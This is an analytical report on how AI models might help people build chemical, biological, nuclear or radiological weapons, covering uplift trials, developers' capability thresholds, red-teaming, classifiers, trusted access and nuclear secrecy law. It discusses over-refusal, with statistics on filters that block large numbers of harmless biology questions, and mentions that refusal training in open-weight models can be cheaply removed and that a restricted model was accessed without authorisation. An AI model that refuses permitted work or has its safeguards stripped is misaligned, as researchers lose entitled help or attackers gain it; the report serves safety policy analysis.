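The participants' experience is consistent with AI providing a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

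The trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and never required participants to combine the steps into one project. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks, and models have improved since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that supplied the models. The researchers registered their plan in advance and say the funders had no authority over the design, which should ease most worries about the funders' influence.

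### Why experts still disagree about the risk

Part of the disagreement is about practical skill. Gustavo Palacios, the Mount Sinai virologist, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur might take apart but could not put back together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts. The researchers who ran the computer-based trial are less reassured, and think models may be lowering the barriers of both specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise, but participants did no laboratory work, so the trial did not directly test tacit knowledge.

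Hong and colleagues' trial gives some support to Palacios, since about 19 in 20 beginners failed with or without AI. It also shows that experts can be wrong about which steps are hard. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the beginners managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected.

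The barrier may also shift if machines take over some of the handling. In June 2025 SecureBio had a model direct a standard laboratory robot, with a human assistant supplying instructions and photographs. Mueller and Donoughe say AI agents can increasingly carry out relevant tasks in laboratory experiments as well as on a computer.

Experts also differ in whom they worry about. All three trials tested beginners, but Palacios and Kuhn are more concerned about skilled people using AI, and the five Anthropic cases that Gounder summarised involved scientists. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, worries about governments. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he argues that only trusted researchers should have access to such capable models, because Russia, China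 and North Korea are still developing biological weapons.

A trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence about how much AI would help a state laboratory. Testing skilled users is harder because researchers need tasks that experts can't already do, and judges who would recognise success. Mueller and Donoughe call measuring this "super-expert" uplift the most challenging of the hard cases SecureBio plans to work on. There is therefore the least evidence about skilled users, the group that most worries some of the best-informed experts.

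Experts who accept the same numbers can disagree about what they mean. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of how much uplift is too much. Making a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task may sound minor, but to someone who thinks one successful attack could kill millions, any increase in a small probability is serious. Dozens of experts told The New York Times that AI is one of several technologies that have meaningfully increased the risk, which is compatible with most experts' view that a major catastrophe is still unlikely. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

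Nobody can responsibly settle the argument by testing whether people with AI can build a weapon, because a participant who succeeded would have made one and would know how to do it again. Failure could be dangerous too. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a test must be safe even when participants make mistakes, so it can't include harmless ingredients that become hazardous if mixed wrongly. Researchers can therefore only use harmless substitutes for separate steps, which Steph Guerra of RAND calls "snapshots".

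Combining results for individual steps into an overall estimate is mostly guesswork. If a project has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to about 8%, so a small benefit at each step becomes a large one overall. But if there is also a sixth step, such as obtaining a controlled material, at which 99 out of 100 people fail with or without AI, the chance of completing the project rises from about 0.03% to about 0.08%. The relative increase is the same, but the attacker almost certainly fails either way. Trials of the first five steps would not measure how hard the sixth is.

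Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large laboratory studies to find where AI helps, then building tests for those points that developers can repeat cheaply on each new model. This would be better than asking models virologists' questions and hoping the answers predict what a beginner can do in the lab. The approach would take weeks or months to set up, and developers would have to update it as models and their users changed.

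### The gap in chemistry

All three trials used biology tasks, and there is much less evidence of this kind about chemical weapons. The three model reports from spring 2025 listed 12 kinds of test between them. Only one of the 12 had chemistry in its label, and it also covered biology.

In the best-known chemistry result, reported by MIT Technology Review, a drug-discovery AI generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. This was done on a computer, so it doesn't show that anyone could make the molecules or turn them into a weapon, or whether a chatbot would help a beginner try. Amazon's image test has the same limitation.

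The ratio of 1.4 from biology cannot substitute for a chemistry result, because the technical steps are different. A chemistry trial would need its own harmless task and enough participants for more than nine to finish.

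## Does expert advice make AI models harder to misuse?

Expert advice probably makes AI models harder to misuse when people can access them only through the developer's service, and it probably protects best against attackers with little skill. No published study appears to measure how much of that protection comes from the experts rather than from the engineers or the model itself. Developers have published more about how experts' findings inform decisions about how dangerous a model is, and how those decisions lead to blocked answers.

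### From an expert's finding to a threshold decision

In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has reached CB-1, so it treats a model as CB-1 if it is about as capable as earlier models it treated that way. It did not claim proof that Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold. The experts' opinion mattered more for CB-2. Red teamers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts. It also made scientific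 errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts and was therefore below CB-2.

Here the experts' findings were a reason against a stricter classification. The same happened with Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored modestly higher than its predecessors on automated tests, but red teamers still found its strategic judgement poor. Good advisers will sometimes report that a model is less dangerous than its scores suggest. If they are wrong, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

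The classification does not settle the safeguards by itself. Anthropic treats all six models below as CB-1 and none as CB-2, but protects them differently:

| Model | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Filters against help with known weapons | The public |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Filters, plus limits on dual-use biology research | The public |
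| Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards adapted to life-science and security work | Mainly vetted users |

Some models get no expert review. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, a small model, and reasoned that it must be below CB-2 because stronger models were. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but the inference could be wrong, since Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test.

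MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the CB-2 decision depends on labour-intensive evaluations. One reason, according to Jasper Götting of SecureBio in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the Financial Times, is that detecting a jump in biology ability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments, whereas a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect on a computer. Without those experiments, a developer has to rely more on expert judgement, which outsiders cannot easily check.

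The wording of the threshold matters too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that assisted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic changed this to a model that could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The company calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A red teamer who found that a model usefully helped a competent team might have reported that it met the old threshold but not the new one.

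OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is its "High" threshold. The first model it treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card also puts that life-science model at High, one level below "Critical". OpenAI says it will not release a High model until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees the decision. They can delay a release, limit who may use the model or turn off features.

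Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the criteria before a trial begins, including who counts as a non-expert and how much improvement counts as material, so that less is left to judgement afterwards. In Amazon's own study, experts graded written plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Some plans made with its help earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer that looked only at the quality of the instructions could have reached a more alarming conclusion.

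Even with fixed criteria, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that several experts think the field has produced many measurements without first agreeing on risk tolerances or red lines. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone, but has no special authority to decide how much help society should accept.

### From a decision to a blocked answer

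Once a developer decides that a model needs protection, it trains the model to follow the rules that experts helped to draft. It also trains a classifier on examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, which biologists and chemists help to sort. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also lists monitoring after the event, access controls and a bounty programme, which give the company more chances to catch what the classifier misses.

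Several layers of safeguards work much better than one if they fail on different requests. If training stops 90% of harmful requests and a classifier, tested alone, stops 95%, only 0.5% get past both when their failures are unrelated. But if the requests that fool the classifier also fool the model, 5% get through and the training adds no protection. Red teamers who attack the whole system, as OpenAI's do, can find out how much the failures overlap, which testing each layer separately would not show.

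A safeguard also has to be running for expert advice on its design to help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover those conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The contractors may all have been harmless, but the classifiers could not have detected any misuse in chats they didn't cover.

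### Fewer harmful answers and fewer attacks

The most useful study would compare two sets of safeguards for the same model, one built with biologists and chemists and the other by engineers alone. Red teamers who did not know which was which would attack both, and the researchers would count how many harmful answers and harmless requests each set blocked. Nobody appears to have published such a study. OpenAI says experience with earlier models significantly improved its systems and human review, but gives no before-and-after figures.

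Comparing successive models is a poor way to measure the effect of expert advice, because much else changes between them. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on requests that broke Anthropic's rules. The test covered many kinds of harm, and a score that close to 100% leaves little room to show improvement. Comparing two versions of one model, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows what a set of safeguards does, but not which of those safeguards exist because of expert advice.

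The best evidence that the experts help is less direct. They find faults that engineers would probably miss. Their findings also show that faults remain. Teran notes that SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would hold against people trying to get around them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that doubt in the model's system card.

All of this evidence concerns harmful answers in tests. There is very little evidence on whether fewer people attempt attacks or fewer succeed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. WDBO reports that one case involved a request for help making a virus more harmful.

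Nearly all the cases in the report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. Strict safeguards may have deterred people from misusing Fable and Mythos, but limited availability could also explain the difference. Only vetted users had access to Mythos, and Fable was on the market for only the last part of the period. The number of cases is also hard to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring will catch more misuse even if the total stays the same. Attackers who give up on Claude and go elsewhere also drop out of Anthropic's figures.

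Some attackers use several companies' products. The Irish Times reports that researchers at the University of Cambridge found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, sometimes to work on explosive devices. Explosive devices are not CBRN weapons, and developers may guard against them less strictly. But the example suggests that a determined group refused by one model may just try another.

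Overall risk can rise even as safeguards improve, because the models are improving too. In April 2026, by Teran's account, Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview as "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. By September, the company described the chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1 as "low but not negligible". These are judgements rather than measurements, and they differ by only one word, but the change suggests a higher risk.

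### What false alarms cost

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model. It knew that this would frustrate biologists and produce many false positives, or harmless requests wrongly treated as dangerous. Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times, so researchers still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

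They can lose valuable capabilities. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. Scientists Teran interviewed also said safeguards often restrict well-intentioned work.

Even a much more precise filter than Fable 5's would mostly stop harmless people, because so few users are dangerous. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are really dangerous is then

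*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For *f*, we can borrow a real number. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and chemical weapons were one of the main subjects on which it did so. (This is a model's refusal rate on a test, not a classifier's error rate with real users, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.) The other two numbers are invented. Take ten million biology questions, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones:

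| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | About 23,000 |
| Answered | 5 | About 9,976,900 |

The filter blocks about 242 harmless questions for each dangerous one it stops. If biologists rewrote the rules and halved the false alarms, about 11,500 more people would get their answers, but over 99% of the blocked questions would still be harmless. The filter would block equal numbers of harmless and dangerous questions only if it wrongly blocked about one harmless question in 105,000.

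The filter can still be a good idea, because a false alarm may delay a researcher by an hour, while a successful attack could kill a great many people. But because so many alarms are false, a company should not treat a blocked user as a suspect, and it needs a second check before it suspends anyone. If reviewers cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 230 harmless cases and 90 dangerous ones would remain, few enough for a team of specialists to investigate.

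The other problem is the five dangerous questions that the filter let through. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said the company needed "near perfection" in detection, with people ready to act quickly on anything the automated systems miss. A developer can catch more dangerous requests by making the filter more sensitive, but that usually blocks more harmless ones too. Expert advice is most useful when it helps a filter distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar, because that can reduce both kinds of error.

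### Trusted access and the risk of trusting the wrong person

One response to these false alarms is trusted access. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which began in May 2026, sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for teams that build defensive tools, such as models of how epidemics spread. Universities, companies, nonprofits and other qualified groups anywhere in the world can apply. Government bodies in the United States and allied countries have a separate route.

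The first users of GPT-Rosalind show the kind of work the company intends it for. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, plans to test its ability to assess suspicious sequences. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use it in protein engineering. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants the world to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat, also has access.

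OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the controls that come with this access. OpenAI monitors use where appropriate and can narrow or withdraw access later. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research (work that could make a pathogen more harmful). For government users, experts also review the scientific results the model helped produce.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. These checks cover the employer more than the individual people who work there. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI companies can "piggyback" on the protocols drug companies already use for dangerous materials. That seems reasonable for a large drug company with a safety department, but less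 so for a start-up with four employees.

Monitoring vetted users is also difficult. A virologist's ordinary questions may resemble the ones a public filter blocks, so the topic alone is a weaker warning sign. An expert reviewer can judge the questions better by comparing them with the project the virologist described when applying. This is a good reason to approve particular projects instead of giving scientists general permission.

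Someone who fails the vetting might still get access by using another person's account. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to vetted partners working on cybersecurity, and Teran writes that there were reports of unauthorised access within days. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked passwords and other credentials on public forums and black markets, but cancelling a stolen login doesn't undo the release of any answers the user has already received.

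### Why these safeguards do little for open-weight models

Most of these protections depend on the developer's servers. When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, each request passes through those servers, so the company can run a classifier, keep records and close an account. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, the developer can't do any of these things. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the user can change that training.

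Developers of open models can consult leading biologists and train a model to follow their advice, but a user can then undo that training. RAND's tests showed that doing so is cheap, and the team judged it to be within reach of many capable actors. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, but Steph Guerra, who led the RAND team, says it is unclear whether they will ever succeed. Guerra also notes that people can get around the safeguards on closed models.

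Experts can still help before the release of an open-weight model, when the developer can decide to hold it back or leave out an ability. The decision deserves more care than it would for a hosted model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But a developer who holds a model back also gives up benefits, because open-weight models support independent research and let organisations run AI without depending on another company.

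Limits on training data could help as well. Guerra told Axios that scientists could keep producing the biological data needed to cure diseases while allowing only legitimate researchers to use the datasets most relevant to misuse. Hospitals and universities already share some human genome data this way to protect patients' privacy. The approach would not affect models or data already in circulation, and it would require biologists to judge which datasets are dangerous enough to justify the inconvenience.

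### Where expert advice fits in RAND's nine measures

Since no single safeguard will stop everyone, RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that would work together. Its report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, came out in August. The measures fall into four groups:

- **Access to information (three measures).** These include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems.
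- **Access to materials (one).** Suppliers would screen more products and customers.
- **Detection (two).** Developers would monitor the use of AI models in real time, and companies, agencies and governments would share warning signs.
- **Deterrence (three).** Early warning, rapid response and the ability to trace an attack to its source would make an attack less attractive.

The expert work that AI developers pay for mainly affects the first and third groups, which contain five of the nine measures. The other four measures depend largely on suppliers, public health agencies and investigators. Those four also need experts, but an AI company cannot put them in place by improving its model.

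The most important measures depend on the attacker. Cutting off information and materials may stop a person working alone with little money. Guerra says that model safeguards by themselves "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program", although early detection and the prospect of being identified might. Even perfect advice to AI developers would therefore probably make little difference against a state with its own weapons scientists.

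Shared detection could reveal misuse that no developer's advisers can detect alone. A biologist at an AI company may see a slightly odd question, and a supplier may see a slightly odd order, but neither has enough reason to act. Together, the question and the order might be a clear warning. Companies and governments would need a common system for exchanging such information, and rules to protect the many harmless customers whose names would end up in it.

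In February 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers, which they now do voluntarily. Analysts cited by Teran doubt that the bill's screening method can keep up with AI design tools.

RAND has not quantified how much its nine measures would reduce the risk, and says only that together they could lower it meaningfully. It warns that some will take years to build and that several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Expert advice to AI developers is one of the quicker things to improve, since a company can hire a biologist within a month, while an international system for sharing warnings needs governments to agree first.

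## How does weapons knowledge differ between biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological threats?

Hiding knowledge protects against some of these weapons more than others. Much of the science behind biological weapons is in medical journals, but few people have the laboratory skill to misuse it. US law keeps much nuclear weapons knowledge secret, yet the hardest thing for a new bomb programme to get is usually fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction. Chemical weapons knowledge is about as public as biological, though a treaty controls many of the chemicals. For a radiological weapon, the main obstacle is getting a strong radioactive source.

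| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much is published | Most of the science | Most of the science | Basic physics, few weapon details | Most of the science |
| How much is secret by law | Little | Little | A great deal | Little, mainly security plans |
| Importance of practical skill | Very high | High | High, across a large team | Lower |
| Materials as a barrier | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
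| Overlap with beneficial work | Very large | Very large | Moderate | Large |

These are broad judgements with many exceptions. Some draw on *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which is based on a year of surveys and interviews with experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but not radiological ones. It divides the route to a weapon into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, all of which an attacker has to complete. It concludes that AI helps most with research, much of which people can do on a computer.

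Bajema and Zarka also argue that AI is most useful where relevant data is plentiful, and that civilian industry produces most of this data. Drug companies generate huge amounts of data about proteins, but almost nobody has a civilian reason to study how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. They therefore expect commercial AI to overlap with weapons work most in biology and chemistry and least in the nuclear field. A US defence agency funded the study, whose findings are expert opinion because there are hardly any real cases to examine.

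### Why a nuclear scientist may have to stay silent

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Nuclear weapons information in the United States is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials have released it. The legal name for it is Restricted Data, and lawyers often call it "born secret". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information about:

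- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, the legal term for fissile material
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Reactor textbooks are legal because officials have released most of the basic science. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials must keep reviewing Restricted Data and release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". But *Title 42* of the U.S. Code also restricts the sharing of unclassified security plans for nuclear material and of some weapon details that officials have already declassified.

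The US government has tried to apply the "born secret" principle to people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 it went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. By suing, the government had also revealed that it thought the article was worth suppressing.

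According to eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide, in writing, whether information produced privately in the United States without a government contract is Restricted Data. They cannot delegate the decision. The rule doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear what would happen if a chatbot worked out a weapon detail from public physics. Asking either official to review individual chatbot answers would be impractical.

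A developer can't avoid this problem by asking a weapons designer with a security clearance whether a model's answer is right. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, or say whether they are classified. This applies even if the information is on a public website, because a leak does not declassify it. The reasoning is that a thousand people may have posted bomb designs online, most of them wrong, and a designer who confirms one of them tells readers that it is right.

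The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) explains what counts as a comment. A cleared scientist may read an unmarked public document that contains secrets and may send it to someone. She must not annotate it to show which parts are accurate, or compile a collection of only publications that contain classified information. When experts grade a model's biology answers, they do something much like annotating, and choosing dangerous topics for a test is similar to compiling such a collection.

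Declining to comment can also reveal a secret. If the designer reviews 100 answers, calls 99 unclassified and says "no comment" about the last, the developer learns which one to worry about. The department therefore advises its staff not to comment on that type of information at all. They may discuss a specific point with an uncleared technical expert if they know the point is unclassified, but that mostly helps a developer identify safe answers. A scientist who deliberately confirms a secret can face administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

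Hiring cleared staff would not solve the problem, because they could not share what they knew with uncleared colleagues. They would also need separate computers. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has only now authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data.

### The nuclear classifier

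Governments, rather than individual scientists, decide which secrets to share. The NNSA and Anthropic, which had been working together since April 2024, used this approach to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. They announced it in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a presidential memorandum in October 2024 also called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings.

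According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts modelled on NNSA examples. The agency checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

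The invented prompts also protected users' privacy, since Anthropic did not have to show the government real conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, we can work out what share of the prompts, *h*, was harmful:

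1 − *h* × (1 − 0.948) = 0.962, so *h* is about 0.73.

If the test used about 300 prompts, roughly 219 were harmful and 81 harmless. The classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of the same result. Anthropic said the result suggested that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the harmless prompts were too few to establish that.

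The other limit is that Anthropic used prompts based on the NNSA's list both to train the classifier and to test it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A high score therefore shows that the classifier learned the list's indicators well, but it is much weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a request that the list doesn't cover. Anthropic also can't know what the NNSA left off the list for reasons of secrecy.

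Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviewed groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were a better test than the invented ones, but the red teamers were deliberately asking worrying questions, and a careful attacker would probably try to sound harmless. Anthropic has not reported catching a real attacker this way.

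Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Sharing it may be the most useful part, because no company could have written the list alone. But the arrangement depends on a company's relations with the government. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military uses of Claude.

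A week later, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The department does not appear to have announced what the review meant for the classifier. Anthropic can presumably keep running it, but would need the NNSA's help to update the indicators.

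### Chemistry and the treaty schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals that most concern governments into three lists called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** contains chemical weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use.
- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some civilian uses, usually on a small scale.
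- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in large quantities.

The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. Governments must declare relevant facilities and accept visits from the treaty's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The schedules guide inspections, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

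A developer could not simply turn the schedules into a list of forbidden topics. A model that refused every question about Schedule 3 chemicals would be of little use to much of the chemical industry. A filter based on the schedules would also miss chemicals that nobody has listed, probably including many of the 40,000 toxic molecules that the drug-discovery AI generated, even though the treaty bans using them as weapons. A chemist therefore has to judge what the user is trying to do.

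The Chemical Weapons Convention controls chemicals and conduct much more than information. It prohibits its members from helping anyone make a chemical weapon, but it doesn't make chemistry secret, so AI developers can get advice on chemical weapons more easily than on nuclear ones. They seem to have made less use of that opportunity. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on CBRN evaluations, but the threat models focus on biological risks and the tests are nearly all biological. A reader could assume from the heading that the tests covered all four kinds of weapon.

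Hersman and Nelson argue that pandemic tests cannot fill this gap. A virus can spread from a few infected people, so the tests concentrate on whether someone could make one that works and spreads. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so an attacker has to make or obtain all of it, which raises questions about industrial equipment and suppliers that a virology test does not cover. Even within biology, a pandemic test may be a poor guide to agents that don't pass from person to person.

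They also worry that a company that watches only for pandemics could miss early signs of a biological attack, because someone who asks a model about explosives or chemicals today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". This is plausible, though they give no example of an attacker who moved from explosives or chemicals to biology. They say that companies that publish pandemic tests do not report whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Amazon's image test is at least a partial exception.

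Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, agree that AI-enabled biological weapons get too much attention, but their reason is that hypothetical attacks are distracting officials from weapons that governments already have, such as the toxic chemical Russia is using in Ukraine. Before developers test for more kinds of AI-enabled attack, as Hersman and Nelson want, Arnold and Mauroni would ask what evidence there is that anyone is likely to attempt them.

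As a remedy, Arnold and Mauroni suggest using more data on past incidents. The University of Maryland has a database on attempts by violent groups to get or use CBRN weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024. The team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that private companies could pay for such projects. That would be a good use of an AI developer's money, as long as the developer doesn't treat the past as a complete guide. Earlier attackers had no AI, so data on their attempts can't show what they would have tried with it.

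### Why biologists disagree about the same facts

A vaccine maker needs to know how a virus enters cells, spreads and escapes the immune system, and so does someone who wants to make it more dangerous. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules or inspectors. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether work is legal can depend on its purpose.

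The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2011, when two teams showed they could make a strain of bird flu spread between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. In December, a US government advisory board of scientists and security experts recommended withholding the details. In March 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication, the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and voted unanimously to publish one and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

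The board members had read the same papers, but a third of them disagreed with the majority on the second one. They had to weigh the papers' value for spotting a dangerous natural strain against their value to an attacker, and nobody had measured either. Biologists who review chatbot answers face the same choice with less time and less information about who is asking, which is probably why Esvelt and Google's biologists judged the same conversations so differently.

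A developer can reduce disagreement among experts by asking them narrower questions. Two virologists who disagree about whether an answer is "dangerous" may agree that it is accurate, appears in a standard textbook, and solves a problem that often stops beginners. The developer can then set a rule for answers of that kind. If the developer asks only for an overall verdict, it won't know whether the experts disagree about the science or about how much risk is acceptable.

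### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to inspect welds and sterilise medical equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks sources in five categories by how much harm they could do if handled unsafely. In the United States, organisations need a licence to hold dangerous sources and must report transfers of the most dangerous ones to a national tracking system.

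An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 shows why these controls matter more than hiding knowledge. Scavengers with no relevant expertise took a radioactive source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was. Four people died, 249 were contaminated, and the authorities had to check about 112,000 people for contamination.

Amazon's finding of radiological uplift is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since a better-written plan does little for someone without a radioactive source. The finding still justified extra safeguards, because some people work with these sources every day. A radiological expert can help a developer most by describing the signs that a user has access to a source or is trying to get one. Those signs are much stronger evidence of risk than a question about radiation from a physics student.

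### Can AI replace practical skill?

The argument that the need for practical skill slows the spread of weapons comes mostly from the sociology of science. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made it for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers and found that the job relied heavily on judgement learned by working alongside experienced colleagues. They argued that if designers stopped passing on this judgement, later generations would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

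Some historical evidence supports them. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from a spy at Los Alamos, and Britain had scientists who had worked there, but both took longer to test a bomb than the United States had. They also had to build factories to make fissile material, so missing skills can't explain all of the difference.

Kathleen Vogel applied the argument to biology. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and earlier articles, she criticised US threat assessments for treating published papers and equipment as if they were enough to make a weapon. One of her cases was a laboratory's synthesis of poliovirus from its genetic sequence, which alarmed security officials in 2002. She found that the work still depended on craft skills the published paper didn't convey.

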